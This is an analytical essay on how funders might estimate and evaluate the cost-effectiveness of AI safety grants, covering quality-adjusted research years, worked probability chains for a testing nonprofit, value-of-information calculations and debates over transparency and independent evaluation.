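Funders who can't be sure whether a grant helps or harms still have to choose between grants, and one way is to guess a number for every link in the chain and multiply. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes estimates like this for global health, where the data are much better. It thinks its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had published similar estimates for AI safety charities, and the answer was mostly no. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy replied that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates. Austin Chen of Manifund thought big funders had little reason to publish theirs, since they will raise money anyway and publishing exposes them to criticism.

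### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, released unusually detailed cost-effectiveness models of its own and other groups' programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by an average machine learning research scientist at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to stop people fooling AI models with misleading inputs.

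The model converts all other work into this unit. For example, a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. For each participant,

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt,

where t is the number of years since the programme began. Here s is the value of the jobs the person may get, weighted by the chance of getting them, and a is ability. The terms inside the integral are the share of a working year spent on research (h), its relevance (r), the person's productivity compared with their peak (p), the discount for later work (d) and the chance that they are still in AI (q). The programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

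The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and could work until year 60. The programme moves them from irrelevant research to adversarial robustness, and nothing else varies. Each adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

The Center then added realistic details to four student programmes, one stage at a time. The table shows QARYs per million dollars after each stage.

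| Programme | Cost | Actual costs and participants | Plus chance of a research career | Plus ability and relevance | Plus productivity, leaving AI and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a 10-day fellowship for high-school students | $9M | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
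| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The last stage cuts the estimates by a factor of 20 to 70, largely because the model discounts research by 20 percent for each year of delay. At that rate, a year of work eight years from now is worth about a sixth of a year of work today. The Center discounts later work on the grounds that early work in a young field attracts other researchers. Someone who thinks the most useful safety research needs more advanced models might prefer later work. The discount rate rarely changes the ranking of these four programmes, but the student group comes first at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones.

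Most of the inputs began as quick guesses, which the Center adjusted using the views of its staff and of people who run such programmes. Atlas's organizers were too busy to check the inputs for their programme.

Readers particularly doubted the ability weights. As a benchmark, the Center estimated that paying a talented scientist $500,000 for a year would produce 84 QARYs, or 170 per million dollars. It assumed the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and would work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. One reader asked how the Center had estimated differences in ability. Another found that every ability setting in the code was one and asked where the ten came from.

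If the scientist has average ability, the benchmark falls to 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group goes from slightly worse than the scientist to about eight times better. A funder can probably find scientists well above average by looking at their past work, but the model includes no evidence that the difference is tenfold.

The relevance of the research matters even more. In the model, a 10 percent chance of moving someone into research 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness is worth the same as a 1 percent chance of moving them into research 1,000 times as relevant. The Center acknowledges that two plausible views of relevance could lead to impact estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

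The strangest result came from the Center's models of events for working researchers. A $5,200 social at a machine-learning conference scored 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, about 170 times as many as the talented scientist. The Center assumed that attending would very slightly shift what hundreds of people worked on for years afterwards, which adds up to nearly half a QARY per person. It seems much more likely that the Center overestimated a tiny effect and then multiplied it by hundreds of attendees, though the effect could be real.

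QARYs from different sources may not be comparable either. In the comments on *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the assessor converted the camp's cost of $30,000 per new researcher into 333 QARYs per million dollars, almost the same as the figure for the stipends. This assumed that each researcher contributes ten discounted years. But at the Center's discount rate, even an endless career at constant productivity is worth only about 4.5 years of today's work, unless the researcher is unusually able or works on something more relevant.

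### Newer calculators

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates every step from one person's career to lives saved. It assumes a 0.75 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and that each doubling of all past safety research would cut that risk by a twentieth. In its default case, a new graduate adds 1.7 adjusted years of work to a total of about 15,000, and 30 percent of that contribution would not have happened otherwise. With these defaults, someone would have to give GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year to do as much good as the graduate.

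The student meant these assumptions to be sceptical, but the model counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the eight billion alive today would cut the answer to roughly $450,000 a year. The student took the assumed benefit of each doubling from a forum comment that suggested 5 to 10 percent, and says nobody has measured it. The student now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what AI-sceptical assumptions imply, and recommends that users enter their own numbers.

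The doubling rule does avoid one mistake in an earlier estimate. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* divided the field's chance of preventing disaster by the number of people in it. A reader pointed out that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would, so an extra person adds less than the average.

Manifund tried to evaluate organizations instead of careers. For *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, its evaluator spent about 20 hours looking for the best places to donate. The evaluator separated groups that check whether AI is safe from groups that try to make it safer, then listed 13 nonprofits trying to make it safer with superintelligence in mind. Six were openly seeking donations, but the evaluator couldn't rank them and didn't estimate cost-effectiveness.

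In Manifund's next, narrower attempt, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by scores for the audience's importance, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how much the evaluators agreed with that message, then divided the result by cost. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement. But the normal ranges they suggested for the first two scores allow a millionfold difference between channels with the same viewing time and cost.

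Even the measurable inputs were hard to get right. Trazzi, whose channel they had scored at 18, replied that they had greatly underestimated his viewing time and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. With his figures, the score was 389. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but insisted on counting unpaid work as a cost. Using Trazzi's viewing figures and the $24,000 cost gives a score of about 130. The two still disagreed about the quality scores, but readers could see which numbers were in dispute. In April 2026, Chen said Manifund had no more estimates of this kind in preparation.

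### An estimate for the $2 million grant

An estimate for the hypothetical testing nonprofit needs a number for each of the five links and one for the risk itself. The risk figures below come from forecasts of human extinction by 2100, and 1 percent is a rough midpoint between the forecasts of superforecasters and those of AI experts. The other numbers are illustrative guesses.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
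|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grant makes the organization stronger than it would otherwise have been | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| The stronger organization produces clearly better tests | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| A developer or government uses the results | 10% | 40% | 70% | 7 |
| They make a safer decision that they would not have made anyway | 2% | 10% | 30% | 15 |
| Share of the total risk that this decision removes | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 |
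| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 1% | 3% | 8 |

A forecast for a real grant gives a rough guide to the first three steps. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes how the company FutureSearch had its AI forecaster assess 18 AI safety proposals in 2026. One came from Transluce, which builds tools for testing AI models and asked for $1.96 million. The forecaster estimated the chance that two leading AI companies or safety institutes would document using Transluce's tools in official evaluations by the end of 2028. The estimate was 21 percent if the donor gave nothing, 25 percent if the donor gave $500,000 and 31 percent if the donor gave the full amount.

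The full grant therefore adds 10 percentage points. With the 40 percent in the table's third row, the first three steps multiply to the same figure (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). The 10-point estimate is weak support for that 40 percent, because FutureSearch did not contact the applicants and nobody can observe what happens both with and without the money.

Using the middle values throughout, the cut in risk is

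0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 lives in expectation, at $25,000 each. With all the low values, the cost is more than $800 million per life, and with all the high values it is about $6. The highest estimate of the benefit is about 130 million times the lowest.

That range is too wide if the guesses are independent, because they are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that each true value lies between the low and high figures, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The width of the combined range, in powers of ten, is then the square root of the sum of the squared widths:

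√(0.60² + 0.60² + 0.85² + 1.18² + 4.00² + 0.90²) ≈ 4.4.

The high end is now about 27,000 times the low end. The same correction applies to an estimate by Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) at Founders Pledge. They multiplied uncertainty factors of 3, 10, 10 and 10 to show that a typical climate grant's effect is uncertain by a factor of about 3,000. If those are independent 90 percent ranges, the combined factor is only about 60.

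The fifth step, how much risk a safer decision removes, accounts for about four-fifths of the uncertainty in the testing grant's estimated cost per life saved, measured as variance on the logarithmic scale. If the funder knew that number exactly, the range would shrink from 27,000-fold to 80-fold. Knowing all the other numbers exactly would only shrink it to 10,000-fold. Better evidence about management, testing and use therefore hardly narrows the estimate.

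The expected benefit is higher than the middle estimate because a small chance of a very large benefit raises the average. If the three values in the fifth row are equally likely and everything else stays at its middle value, the expected cost falls from $25,000 per life to about $740. If the high value has a 1 percent chance and the middle value has the other 99 percent, the expected cost is about $12,500. Whether the grant looks better than GiveWell's charities depends on the probability of the high value, which nobody knows how to estimate.

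### What the multiplication leaves out

The links are probably correlated. A well-run nonprofit is more likely both to produce better tests and to get people to use them. Suppose each of two links is equally likely to have a 20 percent or an 80 percent chance of success. If those chances are independent, the average chance that both links succeed is 25 percent. If they are always both high or both low, it is 34 percent. This correlation also widens the range back towards the full 130 millionfold.

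Multiplying probabilities also treats each step as either succeeding or failing. A grant that frees up half a day a week for researchers, instead of a full day, could still achieve part of the benefit. The grant might also lead to the same result by another route, such as testers later joining a government institute and taking their skills with them. In the middle estimate, the first four steps give a 1 percent chance of a safer decision. Another route with a 0.5 percent chance of an equally good decision would raise the grant's value by half.

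Adding detail can bias the estimate too. Someone might split the third step into reading the results, believing them, passing them on and acting on them. Giving each part a 70 percent chance would reduce the step's probability from 40 to 24 percent. But an official who has read and believed a worrying report may be almost certain to pass it on, so each probability has to assume that the earlier parts have already happened.

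The most serious omission is harm, since multiplying positive numbers can never give a negative answer. Suppose the grant also creates a 0.5 percent chance that a developer reads too much into a clean test and releases a dangerous model early, raising the total risk by 0.03 percent of its current level. The two branches then give an expected relative change in risk of

−(0.01 × 0.01%) + (0.005 × 0.03%) = +0.00005%.

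The grant now raises the risk on average, even though it is twice as likely to lead to a safer decision as to an early release.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, built a model that does include possible harm. Its default settings gave a small AI safety project a 96.4 percent chance of having no effect. If there was an effect, it had a 70 percent chance of being good, and a bad effect was 30 percent as large as a good one. With these numbers, the project does more good than harm on average, but it would do more harm than good if a bad effect were more than 2.3 times as large as a good one. Rethink Priorities has a newer model that scores whole funds based on the projects they support.

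### Is it worth estimating at all?

The best argument for these models is that funders who don't write down numbers are still guessing, and nobody else can check their guesses. The reader who searched the Center's code could question its assumption that some scientists are ten times as valuable as others only because the Center had written it down. Funders can also use a model to compare programmes of the same type. The undergraduate stipends scored 18 times as many QARYs per dollar as the summer course, and both scores fell by about the same factor when the Center added discounting, so a funder who doubts the discount rate can still learn from the comparison.

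The main argument against them is that they can make guesses look like measurements. Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* calls this "spurious rigor". Founders Pledge also warns that models favour work that is easy to put in a spreadsheet. The QARY, for example, gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. A funder who already likes the testing grant could also make it look 100 times better by choosing 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent for the fifth step, and nobody could prove the choice wrong.

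Estimates can also go out of date quickly. Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before joining Open Philanthropy, said in the discussion Trazzi started that a line of safety research can go in and out of fashion within a few years.

These objections are strong enough that a funder shouldn't approve or reject the testing grant because of the $25,000 figure. But they don't rule out using the same model to compare that grant with a similar one.

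### Comparisons that survive

Founders Pledge used to score grants in "Petrov points", where one point meant that $1 million would make the future as a whole better by a hundred-millionth of a percent. It dropped them because they were subjective, slow to update and hard to explain. Now its researchers compare grants in pairs and convert the wins and losses into ratings, as in chess. This makes it easier to rank grants, but it doesn't measure how much better one is than another. If one grant were slightly better than another in every comparison, its lead in the ratings would keep growing. Founders Pledge treats a 200-point lead as a tenfold difference in impact, but only by convention.

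Ratios can show the size of a difference when two grants share their least certain links. Suppose a and b are what the grants achieve up to the point where their chains meet, and L is the value of everything after that. Then

value of A ÷ value of B = (a × L) ÷ (b × L) = a ÷ b.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds tools for making estimates, gives the example of someone who has no idea how much good a dollar does for an average person's health and guesses anywhere from 0.001 to 100 healthy minutes. Their guess for five dollars would be 0.005 to 500 minutes. Treating the two guesses as unrelated gives about a one-in-three chance that one dollar does more good than five, which is absurd. The same unknown value of a dollar applies to both guesses, so it cancels when they are compared.

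Suppose the funder is choosing between two testing nonprofits that each want $2 million, look for the same dangers and report to the same developers. The last three rows of the table are the same for both. If the first three steps give one nonprofit a 10 percent chance of having its tests used and the other 5 percent, a grant to the first is expected to do twice as much good, whatever a safer decision is worth.

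The first three rows are still uncertain. If the funder has no other information and the errors for the two nonprofits are independent, two nonprofits that look equally good could differ by up to a factor of about seven. But the funder can investigate these links, unlike the last ones, for example by giving both nonprofits the same set of models with hidden dangers.

L doesn't cancel when the later links differ. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and a test of whether it deceives people address different risks, so L isn't the same for both. A law and a stronger safeguard may differ even more. L also differs between student programmes if one leads people into more relevant research, which is partly why the summer course scored so badly. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested that estimates might still be useful for comparing grants under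 a stated set of assumptions about the world. A funder could then see whether a grant looks good under several sets of assumptions or only one.

Funders can't tell from even a reliable ratio whether either grant is worth making. Two people can agree on the ratio while one thinks both grants help and the other thinks both do harm. If better tests mostly give developers false confidence, L is negative, and the nonprofit that looks twice as good will do twice as much harm.

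## Writing evaluation into the grant

A funder can find out whether developers use one nonprofit's tests more than another's, even though it can't measure what a safer decision is worth. This comparison is much easier if the funder plans for it before paying the grant. By the end of the grant, nobody can measure how the organization was doing at the start, and everyone involved has a reason to prefer the measures that turned out well.

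### Before the award

The funder should write down the weakest link that a study could test, two or three indicators for it, and the result that would change its next decision. No study can test the last link, from safer decisions to lower risk, so the funder has to treat it as an assumption.

| | $2 million for the testing nonprofit | A fellowship that wants money for more places |
|---|---|---|
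| Weakest testable link | Developers or governments use the results | Fellows take safety jobs they would not otherwise have taken |
| Indicators | Dated plans that changed after a test; share of hidden dangers found, compared with another testing group | Share of accepted applicants and near-misses in safety jobs after 6 and 18 months; what employers would have done without the fellow |
| Result that would change the decision | Nobody has used a result within two years | The data rule out a gain of more than 5 percentage points |
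| What the funder would then do | Stop paying for more tests of this kind | Pay for no extra places |

If the funder can't fill in the last two rows, it probably doesn't need the data.

Some grantmakers already work a little like this. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy grants, describes asking early which piece of evidence would most likely change the decision, then getting it. That might take only a 15-minute call with an expert. Levin also mentions a call with a grantee to agree on what would count as success.

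The funder should also record how likely it thinks each result is. According to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), staff at Open Philanthropy often did this, for example by writing that they were 70 percent confident a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. Their forecasts were well calibrated. When they gave a group of events the same probability, the share that happened typically differed from it by about six percentage points. But they were not very good at telling which events would happen. Their average squared error was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, which may have made the results look better than they were.

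A written forecast can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that staff had forecast a 25 percent chance of getting more than 40 applications. They got 474, and concluded that they had underestimated the field's size and quality.

Talent programmes need to keep their application scores and ask every applicant for permission to follow up, because a near-miss comparison depends on both. A programme that collected scores only to choose fellows may need fresh consent, or a documented legal justification, before using them for research. Programmes should also keep each reviewer's score separately, because reviewers can use the same label for different qualities and an average hides this. If two reviewers often disagree by ten points, applicants five points apart are probably similar, which makes the comparison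 fairer.

### During the grant and afterwards

In *Measuring Impact Isn't for Everyone* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), Mary Kay Gugerty and Dean Karlan advise organizations to collect only data they will use. They say collecting data wastes time and money if every possible finding would lead to the same decision. A funder could apply this to its report forms by deleting any question whose answers have never affected a grant.

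Whatever remains should be the same for every similar grantee. If one fellowship counts internships as safety jobs and another doesn't, their placement rates can't be compared. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* offers a possible shared indicator for very different projects. For each of 18 proposals, FutureSearch's employee asked whether a named outsider would take an action that relied on the project's work, required significant resources, and was documented in public records. Passing citations and social media attention did not count. A funder can check this indicator without asking the grantee to fill out a form.

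But the indicator isn't equally demanding for every organization. ControlAI, a campaign group, needed 250 parliamentarians to sign its statements, while Transluce needed only two official users of its testing tools. The AI forecaster thought full funding would raise ControlAI's chance of meeting its target by 31 percentage points, about three times the increase for Transluce. The larger increase doesn't make ControlAI the better grant, since a signature may matter much less than a change in how a company tests its models.

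As in a near-miss comparison, whoever classifies the results should not know who got funding or a place on the programme. The funder should publish the response rate to any survey and follow up rejected applicants as persistently as accepted ones. One commenter on the audit of talent programmes suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now, which would cost $15,000 for 300 people.

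The funder should report on all its grants, including the failures. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) says that because giving depends on a few big hits, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its example is $143,000 that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and won $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund's early spotting was impressive, but the later funding shows that a bigger funder agreed with Manifund, not that the research reduced risk. A reader also needs to know what happened to the other grants from that year.

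### How much evaluation to buy

Suppose a funder is about to renew a $50 million fellowship programme. It sees a 20 percent chance that the programme adds little, in which case the money would be wasted. If the programme works, each dollar does 1.5 times as much good as it would in the funder's next-best grant. Without more information, the funder should renew, because the expected good per dollar is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times that of the next-best grant.

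A $200,000 study could follow past applicants. If the programme adds little, the study has a 60 percent chance of giving a bad result. If the programme works, there is still a 10 percent chance of a bad result. After a bad result, the chance that the programme works is

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4.

Renewing is then worth only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 per dollar, so the funder should spend the money elsewhere. The expected value of the study is

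0.2 × 0.6 × $50M − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $50M = $6M − $2M = $4M.

The study is worth 20 times its cost. The $6 million comes from not renewing a programme that adds little, and the $2 million is the expected loss from closing one that works.

Now suppose a working programme is three times as good as the next-best grant. After a bad result, renewing is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per dollar, so the funder should renew anyway. The study is now worth nothing, even though its price, the size of the programme and the 20 percent doubt are unchanged. Funders who expect a few enormous successes will often be in this position.

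A stronger study could still be worth its cost. If it caught 90 percent of programmes that add little and wrongly failed only 5 percent of those that work, it would be worth $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation similarly recommends using better methods, or not evaluating at all, when an evaluation would be too weak to change anyone's mind. A study is also worthless if the funder has already promised the money or the results will arrive after the renewal.

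In the first example, the study is worth 8 percent of the money it could redirect. At that rate, a similar study of the $2 million testing grant would be worth $160,000, which is less than it would cost, although a simpler check costing $20,000 might well be worthwhile. But a study may affect more money than the grant itself. The Center for Global Development notes that a $2 million evaluation of a $500,000 programme can be a bargain if it helps a government decide on a billion-dollar expansion. It concludes that funders should choose carefully which programmes to evaluate rather than require a study of every one.

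GiveWell does this kind of calculation for real trials. Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* describes a $2 million study that could influence $10 million a year for ten years. GiveWell saw a 30 percent chance that the study would lead it to fund a programme 11 times as good as giving people cash, instead of one 10 times as good. After discounting later years, GiveWell estimated that funding the study was 12 times as good as cash. That is only slightly better than spending the $2 million on the existing programme, because the possible improvement is small.

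Some of GiveWell's studies have been well worth their cost. It put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, which encouraged poor rural workers to migrate for seasonal work. The trial found no effect on migration in one year and a much smaller effect than earlier trials in the next. Without those results, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year. A $4 million trial of New Incentives, which pays families to vaccinate their children, had a better result than expected and led to more than $100 million in grants. These are the examples GiveWell highlights. Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) acknowledge that paying for research leaves less for programmes.

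GiveWell made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, specifically to gain information. If Coefficient spent 1 percent of its expected $1 billion in AI safety grants on evaluation, it could pay for 50 studies at $200,000 each. It might struggle to find that many good questions, or enough people to answer them.

AI safety funders can't score programmes on a common scale as GiveWell does, so any figure like the 1.5 above will be a guess, but they may not need an exact one. In the example, the weaker study can change the decision only if a working programme is less than 2.5 times as good as the alternative. IDinsight's *Improving decisions about evidence* describes a more thorough version of this calculation, which simulates thousands of possible results and counts how often each study design would improve the decision. Itad's *Value of Evaluation* (2016), written for the British aid department,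 accepts that it isn't always possible to put a monetary value on an evaluation's benefits, but says it should always be possible to state what they are.

### Who should do the judging

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that stopped work in 2025 after the main AI safety funders turned it down. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping counties on the American West Coast award money for homelessness services. Applications earned points under a written rubric, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as promised, and everyone could see the scores. Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders rely on informal impressions, so applicants can't tell what to aim for and funders can't check whether their decisions match their values. Green-Lowe wanted them to publish scoring rubrics, which staff could overrule if they explained why in writing.

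A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no functional fund in the world had formalized criteria. Another grantmaker worried that fixed targets would encourage gaming, with advocates arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The manager's claim is too strong, because Coefficient publishes criteria. Its 2026 call for careers programmes, *Request for Proposals*, listed five factors, including the theory of change, the track record and Coefficient's own forecasts of cost-effectiveness. But Coefficient gave no weights, and told applicants that it couldn't offer individual feedback to those it rejected.

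Green-Lowe has an obvious grievance, but research on hiring supports part of the argument, since structured interviews work better than unstructured ones. The comparison with homelessness services is weaker, because an apartment is good for a homeless person, whereas nobody knows how many meetings in Congress make a catastrophe less likely. A rubric would probably make AI safety funders more consistent and easier to question, but it might not make them much better at choosing effective organizations.

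A related dispute is about who should evaluate a programme once it is funded. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, doubts that an outside evaluation would necessarily be better than Coefficient's unpublished investigations, because a safety programme's value depends on technical and strategic questions that few evaluators understand. Experts disagree even about whether well-known safety methods help or harm, and people qualified to judge them are hard to hire.

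Critics answered that nearly every other field prefers independent evaluation, and that expertise in AI safety doesn't make someone good at measuring impact. They also pointed out that other donors can't use an unpublished assessment, and nobody else can check its method. One of the two people who scored YouTube channels for Manifund asked Coefficient to at least publish its analyses of grants above $10 million.

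Both sides are partly right, because an evaluator needs little knowledge of AI to find out how many near-misses got jobs but does need it to judge the quality of the resulting research. A funder could have an independent evaluator do the counting and have AI safety experts score the research without knowing who funded it. Kidd supports the idea of a "GiveWell for AI safety" and would fund one if not for the conflict of interest. Several funders could reduce that conflict by paying for the evaluator together.

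Funders also have reasons to keep some information about grants private. Coefficient Giving no longer writes in detail about every grant, and says it can get similar benefits by explaining its general thinking. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says its databases list the vast majority of grants, but that publicity could occasionally endanger a grantee or make its work less effective. Open Philanthropy's *Challenges of Transparency* says that giving decisions involve a lot of guesswork, which makes them hard to defend in public. Someone at EA Funds has called it a travesty that so many valuable analyses stay private, while arguing that outsiders' unreasonable expectations place a heavy burden on any one organization that opens up.

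Other funders are more open. The MacArthur Foundation's *Information Sharing* says that information about its evaluations should be public, with some room for confidentiality, and GiveWell publishes its forecasts on each grant's page. GiveWell presumably has fewer doubts about individual researchers to disclose, but a $10 million threshold would largely avoid the problem of disclosing such doubts. It would cover organizations such as Kairos and Redwood Research but not a student with a small stipend.

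### What evaluation costs the grantee

The price a funder pays for a study doesn't include the burden on the grantee. *Mismeasuring Impact* (Mosley and Marwell, 2026), which draws on interviews with 54 evaluators, foundation officers and nonprofit managers, found that randomized trials often have too few participants, exhaust staff and favour organizations that are already rich. One children's charity had to expand quickly to make its trial big enough, and the evaluators pushed it to lengthen its programme and add tutoring.

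Trials can also stop an organization from improving. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Marwell and Mosley describe studies that take three to five years and work best if the programme stays the same throughout. By the time the results arrive, the nonprofit may be running a quite different programme under the same name. They also quote a funder of trials who thinks more than 90 percent of the trials he sees are too flawed to be useful for policy.

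Interviews can't show how common these problems are, though a surprising number of the evaluators shared the funder's view. Most of the objections are to long trials that require a programme to stay the same throughout. They apply much less to looking up what past applicants are doing now. Marwell and Mosley themselves recommend faster methods, including small randomized tests of one change at a time. For example, a fellowship could use such a test to compare two ways of matching fellows with mentors.

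#### Safe projects and bold ones

Grantees who expect a funder to judge them on two or three indicators may choose work that is sure to improve those indicators. A theory group could publish several minor results instead of attempting a hard problem. *Our grantmaking process* describes one way to protect bold work: counting what the funder might learn from a grant as part of its value. The fund's managers were the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical, partly to learn whether videos could work. They consider it one of their better grants, though the evidence they give is the number of people the videos reached.

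Another protection is to judge the funder on its whole portfolio. If it expects 10 percent of its bold grants to succeed, it learns almost nothing from one failure. But if 30 out of 30 fail, something is probably wrong, because that would happen only about 4 percent of the time if the 10 percent estimate were right and the grants were independent. This works only if the funder defined success beforehand.

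#### Who should answer for outcomes

Ebrahim and Rangan (2014) argue in *What Impact?* that some grantees shouldn't have to measure long-term results. They think these organizations would do better to measure outputs or effects on individuals, and that funders are best placed to measure effects on whole systems. In *Measuring Social Change*, Ebrahim bases the choice on how well people understand cause and effect and how much control the organization has over the outcome. Where understanding and control are both low, Ebrahim suggests that it may be best to measure only outputs.

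Both are low for most AI safety work. A theory group can take responsibility for the correctness of its proofs and the clarity of its papers, but it can't make a developer use them. It makes sense for the funder to evaluate whether grantees made a difference, because it can see many of them at once and can ask developers which ones did.

A vaccination charity can stop at counting outputs because researchers already know what vaccines do. In AI safety, funders would count papers or tests because nobody knows what they lead to. If grantees report only outputs and the funder doesn't investigate further, nobody will check whether the work matters.

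### When there may be only a few years left

Kidd objected to a lottery for fellowship places because there may be only a few years left, an objection that could apply to any slow study. Another commenter went further and argued that talent programmes plainly work and should spend the money on a talented manager told to improve one short-term measure. That would be sensible if the measure predicted useful safety work, but no one has shown that it does.

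Short timelines make slow studies less valuable. Suppose the funder pays out the $50 million in the example evenly over two years. A study that takes a year can redirect only half of it, so its value falls from $4 million to $2 million, and one that takes 18 months is worth $1 million. A cruder check that took three months and caught only 40 percent of programmes that add little would be worth $1.75 million. The funder should therefore prefer quick studies, but all three are still worth at least five times their $200,000 price.

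Studying earlier cohorts is quick because their 18 months have already passed. The programmes have the scores, and an AI agent can do much of the searching, as Kairos has shown. Budgets are growing so fast that funders may spend far more in the next two years than in the last two. Even a rough answer now could therefore affect more money than a precise one would have a few years ago.
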